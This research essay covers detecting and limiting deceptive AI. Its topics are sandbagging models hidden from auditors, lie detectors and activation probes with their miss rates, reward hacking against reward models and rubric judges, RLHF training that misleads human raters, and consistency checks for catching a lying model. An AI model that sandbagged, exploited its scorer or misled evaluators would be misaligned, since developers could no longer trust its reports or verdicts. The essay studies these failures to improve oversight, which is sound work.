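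Password-locked models could be easier to unlock than real sandbaggers. They follow a simple rule, they had specific training in the ability they hide, and nobody trained them to resist unlocking. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking still worked but took two to four times as many demonstrations.

### An audit of models built to underperform

In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the auditors didn't know which models were hiding something. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers, first without training the models and later with permission to train them. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that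 the blue team gave each model:

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It said it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. After another 80 hours, with training allowed, it was right about Cedar and Maple but had become less suspicious of Oak. A team that called every model harmless would have been right about three of the five.

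Some of the blue team's mistakes came from its expectations about how well a model should perform. The red team had padded Yew, a small open model, to look larger, and the blue team became suspicious when it didn't do as well as they expected of a larger model. Developers auditing a new scorer would face the same difficulty, because they don't know how good it ought to be.

Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training as a precaution in the short term.

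The demonstration had to come from the test on which the model was underperforming, because demonstrations from tests where it was already doing its best did not remove selective sandbagging. So if the developers' scorer sandbags only on long programs, correct verdicts on short ones probably won't fix it. The developers could get one correct verdict on a long program by planting a backdoor in it, but only for the kinds of backdoor people can think of.

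The game is too small to give reliable detection rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, only one blue team examined them, and the tests had clear right answers. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch because it might reason about its plan in writing, or harder to catch because it might resist.

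### Lie detectors

A lie detector would test whether the model is reporting something it disbelieves, without anyone having to know the right answer. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and feeds the answers to a simple classifier. The paper reports that a detector trained on GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told in a sales setting.

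Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance for models of 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 percent for models above 7 billion, and over 90 percent for versions trained to reason. They also found separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. A probe that relies on a few of these directions could miss a lie that shows up only in others.

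*Rift* (2026) reports perfect separation between lies and true statements, using a measure of how complex a model's activations are. The models invented the lies themselves, and telling them to hide the deception didn't make the lies harder to detect. The measure was even higher for hidden lies, but those prompts were longer and length alone can raise the measure, so the researchers don't attribute the increase to concealment. Their experiment had a known true statement to compare with each lie.

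A less direct approach has done badly. It uses sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into thousands of features, which software then labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that features labelled as relating to deception were rarely active when models lied strategically in a game, and that adjusting more than 100 of these features did not stop the lying. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

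High headline figures can conceal how many lies a detector misses. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification by AI agents and reports an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen falsified case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one 97.9 percent of the time. With the alarm set to go off on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsified cases. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. Suppose the developers check 100,000 answers that include 100 lies, and the same rates apply:

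| False-alarm rate | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 |
| 1% | 19 | 999 |

At the looser setting, about one alarm in 36 corresponds to a real lie, and 43 lies go undetected. The alarms might be useful for choosing what to investigate, but their absence wouldn't justify trusting an answer. The probe also read the activations of a second model as it processed transcripts from Google's Gemini, so it detected signs of falsification in the text and had no direct access to what Gemini believed.

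The most thorough comparison of lie detectors is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tests four detectors: a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, an established activation probe, a new probe applied after asking the model whether it lied, and a language model that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The researchers first told 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. All four detectors generally worked better on more capable models.

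They then trained 13 models to keep a secret. One type believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another type did badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages. The researchers checked that each model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief, so they had good grounds for calling the denials lies.

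Three of the detectors did far worse on these models. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Guessing scores 0.50. The new probe did best of the three at 0.65, the same score a detector would get by flagging 40 percent of lies and 10 percent of honest statements. The chain-of-thought reader scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

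Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier probe whose developers had reported catching at least 96 percent of lies with 1 percent false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent.

### Why a detector needs known lies

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need statements they can confidently label as lies or as honest. Labeling them is harder than checking whether they are true, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack such examples, and that many apparent examples of deception have a simpler explanation.

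A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be acting on a learned reflex, misleading them without intending to, as a stick insect misleads predators. A model may also be playing a part. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in the style of a thriller, describing its own posture and steady voice. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction and expecting the reader to know that.

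A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, it kept to that identity and was very hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

Researchers can respond by verifying the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues did this, but they point out that it is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something else is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test models whose lies someone can detect in at least one setting.

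A lie detector is therefore another scorer, and validating it again requires assuming that accuracy on cases people can check carries over to cases they can't. The known lies correspond to the 800 checkable items, and the lies that matter most correspond to the other 200. The two groups differ systematically, because the known lies are the ones people could confirm.

This leap is arguably smaller. Researchers can produce as many lies as they need about well-known facts, and lying about a capital city might look the same inside a model as lying about a backdoor in code. If so, the detector would only have to recognize lying, not understand the code. The early results with follow-up questions support this, since one detector worked across several models and kinds of lie. The results on models trained to keep secrets count against it, because the detectors failed when the lie came from training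 instead of a prompt, even though the questions were no harder.

How much this matters depends on what developers want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95 percent probability that a model doesn't have a particular goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach for current methods. To act on the scorer's 0.97, developers would need something close to the strong hope to be true, because they would be treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that the scorer is honest.

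### Chains of thought and confessions

The chain of thought currently gives the clearest evidence of deception. If a model writes that it will deny knowing something and then denies it, there is little doubt that it lied. Smith and colleagues consider deception labels based on the chain of thought sound for current models, which are much less capable when they can't reason in writing.

The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence. Labels based on the chain of thought count all unwritten deception as honesty, so a detector that only detected written admissions would get a perfect score in testing. The researchers also expect that future models may do more reasoning without writing it down, or may not reason in ordinary language at all.

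Developers already rely on written reasoning to some extent. *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the same newsletter, thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging in its tests for dangerous abilities, in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic doesn't assume that a sandbagging model would always reveal this in its reasoning, but thinks it unlikely that it would never do so. He doubts this will continue to hold and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest. If a sample of 1,000 contained no visible sandbagging, the true rate of visible sandbagging would be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but this would put no limit on the rate of sandbagging that left no trace in the transcripts.

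An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so it has no chain of thought to read. Developers who want this evidence about a scorer would have to use a model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. They could already read the chain of thought of the model that wrote the million-line program, though it could be far longer than the program.

Another option is to train the model to confess, by asking it after each answer whether it was honest and rewarding accurate admissions. This may be easier than training it to be honest, since the reward for confessing can be separate from the reward for the answer. Confession training wouldn't help if the scorer simply didn't notice the backdoor. Cooney and colleagues also think one could probably train a model with bad goals that it isn't aware of enough to report, even if it is honest.

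Rewarding accurate confessions also requires someone to know which answers were lies. The developers could check a confession about a short program against the verdict they had established and what the model had shown it knew, but they couldn't do this for the million-line program. A model that had learned which lies people could discover might confess only to those.

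## Using the scorer as a training target

So far the developers have only used the scorer to judge whether a finished program is safe. They could also use it to get safer programs, either by having the strong model write 100 versions and keeping the one with the highest score, or by training the model to write programs that score well. Both methods select for high scores, and a program can score high because it is safe or because the scorer made a mistake. So even if the scorer is accurate enough to judge finished programs, it may be unsafe to use in either of these ways.

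### Picking the best of 100 answers

Suppose the score of each answer is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 answers averages about 3.55.

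Only half of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that in this situation the expected quality of an answer, given its score, is

quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the winner's quality is 3.55 × 1/2, or about 1.77. That is much lower than its score, but still far above the average answer's quality of 0. With errors like these, choosing from more answers always helps. Choosing from 10,000 instead of 100 would raise the winner's quality to 2.72.

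### When a few errors are very large

The result is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x². Quality has the same distribution as before.

| | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two random answers | 75% | about 80% |
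| Quality of the best-scored of 100 | 1.77 | about 0.3 |
| Quality of the best-scored of 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0.03 |

The second scorer is better at comparing two answers, because most of its errors are nearly the same size and cancel out. But among 10,000 answers, its largest error is typically about 120, while the best answer has a quality of about 4, so the answer with the largest error almost always gets the top score. Developers who compared these scorers on ordinary pairs would choose the wrong one to optimize.

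Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of answers above it falls back to that of an unselected answer if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

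They also show that heavy tails can defeat the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. For each answer the trained model gives, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers. Training maximizes

average score − β × divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that learned to give such answers 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.08. It could do the same with errors above 1,000,000 by giving them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence would be about 0.00015. So a model can get a very high average score while remaining almost identical to the original and no better in quality.

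Real reward models may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, overrated. Outputting the best string 1 percent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about that scorer, but their optimistic theorems require its errors to be independent of quality, and they think the errors probably are not. They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

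### Experiments with a gold scorer

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can safely optimize against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. This "gold" scorer labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

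They optimized in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence that best-of-n causes has an exact formula:

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Selecting the best of n answers makes an answer that beats a share q of all answers n × qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average, among the winners, of the logarithm of that ratio, which is log n + (n − 1) log q. Since log q averages −1/n among the winners, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6.

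With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty's strength. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the results worse, and at d = 4 they are no better than the original model's. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

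The independent normal errors in the first example could not produce this decline, so Gao and colleagues infer that the proxies' errors were of another kind. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. When the model being optimized was larger, its gold score improved less but peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers could see the turning point only because they had the gold scorer. The proxy's score kept rising after that point, so someone with only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The developers with the million-line program have only a proxy.

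Methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, don't solve this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold scorer. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

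### Weak labels under optimization

Burns and colleagues did not optimize against their student models, and Leike listed how robust such reward models are to optimization as an important question his team had not yet studied. Later experiments provide some evidence on parts of this question.

Random errors in the labels make reward hacking worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares proxies trained on clean labels with proxies trained on labels with 25 percent noise. Under best-of-n, true reward fell more sharply when the labels were noisy, and the drop was also more apparent with fewer labels.

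Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-scorer design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the divergence and M is the number of labels. Going from 1,000 labels to 1,000,000 would raise the limit set by the labels by only about 41 percent. The pattern survived when they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed about a third of them.

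More labels would not remove the security reviewers' blind spots. If reviewers think programs look cleaner without a certain slow security check, a scorer trained on a million of their verdicts will learn that preference more precisely. A model trained against that scorer will then write more programs without the check.

Scorers trained on reliable labels for easy problems have done better. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues trained a mathematics model against such a scorer. The model scored 34.0, compared with 33.0 for the best earlier model, which had trained on problems of every difficulty.

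None of these experiments combines a labeller with predictable blind spots and a scorer more capable than the labeller, as Leike's proposal does. In the gold-scorer studies, a model larger than the proxy produces the labels. A more capable scorer might make fewer exploitable mistakes of its own, but a model optimized against it would still learn to exploit the mistakes the scorer had learned from people.

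### Training that misleads people

Optimization could also make answers harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. For the story questions, the researchers trained two versions of the model, one with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and one with a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences. For the programming problems, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

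| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test its evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was responsible. A probe that detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did little better than chance here.

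In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenged this evidence. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. When neither the model nor the reward model can find the right answer, the model can gain little except by sounding convincing.

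Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the missing information again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut short.

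*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to read long sources, and that many companies also cut off long inputs.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, and people shouldn't cite the experiment's error rates as typical of it. But the flawed setup is closer to the problem of unknown answers, where the scorer may also lack what it needs to tell right from wrong. Still, a strong model might well know whether its program has a backdoor, while the model in the experiment usually could not have known the answer.

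*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of its answers received the top rating, 48 percent more than before. In a test about marketplace products, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can train models on mathematics by checking the final answer, but they can't check advice to a patient this way. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers turned to rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and give each criterion a number of points. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total points that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for a program gives 5 points for checking users' permissions, 3 for encrypting passwords and 2 for documenting outside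 connections. A program that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a known answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

The reward then depends on the judge applying the criteria correctly and on the rubric including what matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and compared the judge's decisions with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three models rejected.

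| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria before training, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. For example, it accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only mentioned the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

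The stronger judge avoided most of this, but a better judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. Strong models rated the trained model's answers higher than the original's when they graded by the rubric, but lower when they graded without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric that doesn't mention backdoors spread over several files would give no reward for avoiding them. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training begins.

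Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a failure that even a gold scorer did not detect. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before scoring and others did not. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree, but using them as training targets gave very different results. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern, in which the training score rises and the gold score eventually falls.

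Models trained against reasoning judges earned very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a systematic way to score well without doing what users asked. The same method also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative-writing test, where an 8-billion-parameter model beat the baseline about 90 percent of the time and ranked above several leading models. The researchers discovered the problem only because people could see what was wrong with the answers.

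### Remedies

The KL penalty mostly has the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve results. Limiting each answer's score to a fixed range would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, and a classifier's probabilities already lie between 0 and 1. But a scorer with this limit can still give 0.97 to every program with a hidden backdoor.

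Developers can also train several scorers and use the average or the lowest score. If three scorers give a program 8, 7 and 2, using the 2 removes most of the benefit of fooling only the other two scorers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this idea by training against a set of plausible rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Mistakes that all the scorers learned from the same reviewers would remain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out some rubric criteria at random at each step, so the model has less chance to exploit any one of them.

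Fresh labels address a different weakness, which is that training makes the model's answers less like the ones the scorer learned from. Developers can ask people to label the new answers and then retrain the scorer. This should work well when people can recognize the new faults, as they could in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But if training has made wrong answers more convincing, the fresh labels may be worse than the old ones. In the disputed human study, people's error rate in judging programs rose from 31 to 46 percent, so a scorer retrained on their later verdicts would have learned from more mistakes.

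Developers could avoid much of the damage if they knew when to stop training. The law that Aouad and colleagues found suggests keeping the divergence near the logarithm of the number of labels, or about 11.5 for 100,000 labels. But the exact limit also depends on how informative the labels are about other prompts, which is hard to measure, and the calculation assumes that the labels reflect true quality apart from random noise.

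Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, the training reward didn't show when the panel's scores peaked. But the signal measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

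A second, stronger judge could also indicate when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* describes comparing its scores with the training judge's every 20 steps, while acknowledging that the stronger judge is not ground truth. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's score curve by a constant and could not make one curve fall as the other rises. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of trouble, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that training is going well, because the effect of a bias can grow as training produces more of the answers it favours. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores from both the training judge and the gold judge rose while the answers got worse.

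## Consistency as a substitute for known answers

Developers who don't know the right answers can still compare a model's answers with one another. Suppose one answer is that a million-line program has no backdoor, and a later answer is that one of the program's files lets in anyone who types a certain password. The developers can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without reading the code.

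Leike uses this idea in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* to make a case for trusting models. He argues that the more ways people have to catch a model lying, the harder it is for the model to lie. A model that passed many different consistency checks would be either truthful or an "incredibly consistent liar". Each new check raises the minimum ability a liar needs to pass them all, so people only need enough checks to put that minimum above their best model's ability.

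He lists seven kinds of check and leaves the list open. The last column applies each one to the million-line program:

| Check | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | The model's work on a whole task and on its parts | A verdict on the program and separate verdicts on its modules |
| Explanations and critiques | The model's behaviour and its own comments on it | A verdict of "safe" and the faults the model lists |
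| Cross-examination | Answers to the same question asked in different ways | "Is it safe?" and "How would you break in?", in separate sessions |
| Weak-to-strong copies | The model's claims and those of a copy trained on human labels | Its verdict and that of a copy trained on the reviewers' verdicts |
| Interpretability | The model's claims and what people understand of its inner workings | "No backdoor" and no internal sign of one |
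| Logic and probability | All of the model's statements together | Probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" that add up to 1 |
| Stated principles | The model's behaviour and its own reading of its instructions | The code and the model's account of what "secure" requires |

The argument leaves out a third kind of model, which is honest, consistent and wrong. It also assumes that the checks don't all miss the same lies, that lying consistently is harder than telling the truth, and that false beliefs eventually lead to contradictions.

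### What a failed check proves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) show how people can detect a model's errors without knowing the right answers, by choosing questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. A team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the tournament but only a 30 percent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

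Inconsistent verdicts limit how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose the model judges whether each of 200 programs is safe or unsafe, nobody can check the answers, and it then judges the programs again after someone has consistently renamed all the variables. The renaming doesn't change whether a program is safe, so each pair of verdicts should match. If 30 pairs don't match, each of them contains one wrong verdict. At least 30 of the 400 verdicts are then wrong, so accuracy is at most 92.5 percent. If every pair matches, accuracy could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

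Passing several consistency checks at once doesn't show that the answers are correct. If a forecaster answers "50 percent" to every question, the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, rephrasing a question doesn't change the answer, and the answers satisfy Bayes' rule because both sides equal 0.5 × 0.5. Fluri and colleagues say that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no mistakes.

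The checks find real mistakes in very strong systems. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, and in 0.6 percent of them Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a move, but after that move it estimated the chance at 0.

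These mistakes became rarer as Leela got stronger, but not quickly. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find large failures turned up as many as nine times more of them than random sampling did. Chess is unusually well suited to consistency tests because its rules supply exact symmetries that an amateur can verify. Developers can rename variables in a program, but few such changes bear on whether it has a backdoor.

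The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. It was much more consistent on these cases than in forecasting, probably because each case contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule. The researchers note that such a rule needn't be legally correct.

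### Whether enough checks would rule out a liar

Suppose each of Leike's seven checks misses half of all lies. If the checks miss lies independently, 1 lie in 128 gets past all seven, but if they all miss the same lies, half of all lies do. So the number of checks matters less than how often they miss the same lies.

An experiment on forecasting gives some evidence about this. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both versions together, which should make its answers about an event and its negation agree. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

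| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 answering both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Answering both versions nearly eliminated the negation failures, but the other two kinds became somewhat more common. This supports Leike's argument in one way, because a model that passes one check doesn't automatically pass the next. But it is also a problem for training models to be consistent, because developers can only train on a finite list of checks, and a model that passes those may be no more consistent in general. The researchers call this a small bit of evidence, and it comes from prompting 2023 models, not from training.

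Most of Leike's checks compare what a model says with other things the same model says or does, so one false belief, or one settled decision to hide a backdoor, could affect both sides of the comparison. Interpretability adds a different kind of evidence, and the weak-to-strong copy adds human labels, though the copy starts with the same pretrained weights and may learn the reviewers' mistakes.

Fluri and colleagues present it as an assumption that lying is harder than telling the truth. This is plausible, because a truthful model can answer each question from what it believes, while a liar has to work out what else would be true if its lie were true, and reach the same story in separate sessions without communicating between them. But some lies need very little invention. A model hiding a backdoor could answer every question as if the security reviewers' picture of the program were correct.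 This is the human simulator again, and a model that can predict what the reviewers believe already has a consistent story.

Truthful models also contradict themselves. GPT-4 broke Bayes' rule in more than half of the tests, presumably without lying in any of them, so developers who saw a contradiction would have to decide whether it was a lie or an ordinary mistake. Leike compares the ability a liar needs with how well the best model can lie. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how well the best model can lie, so nobody would know when they had enough checks.

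A false belief can be consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies wrong answers that language models repeat each time they are asked the same question. Larger models made far fewer of the mistakes that vary between responses, but the repeated mistakes were as common or more common. Comparing repeated answers therefore misses a growing share of mistakes as models improve. All four types of error detector the paper tested struggled with the repeated mistakes.

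Consistency checks work better when they compare a model's claim with something people can observe. If the model says that no part of the program connects to the internet, the developers can run the program and watch its network traffic. To go undetected, a false claim must then match what they observe as well as the model's other claims. But a backdoor that stays inactive until someone sends the right message may produce nothing to observe.

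### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can also use consistency to find a model's beliefs instead of testing its statements. Collin Burns, later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, and three colleagues proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS searches a model's internal activations for truth without using any labels. It relies on the claim that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model share.

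The method starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both versions and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself doesn't stand out. Then they train a linear probe, which converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. For each question, training minimizes

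loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Suppose the question is whether a program is safe:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
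| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. So even if the probe has found truth, the loss doesn't indicate which end of its scale means "true". In experiments, researchers choose whichever direction is right more than half the time, which requires knowing some of the right answers.

Other features can have the same loss as truth. Suppose a set of political statements contains equal numbers of each combination of true or false and left-wing or right-wing. One probe tracks whether a statement is true and another tracks whether it is left-wing. The table shows p(yes) and p(no) for the question "Is this statement true?":

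| Statement | Truth probe | Leaning probe | Loss for either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, left-wing | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 |
| True, right-wing | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 |
| False, left-wing | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 |
| False, right-wing | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 |

The leaning probe is right about only half of the statements, but it is every bit as consistent as the truth probe.

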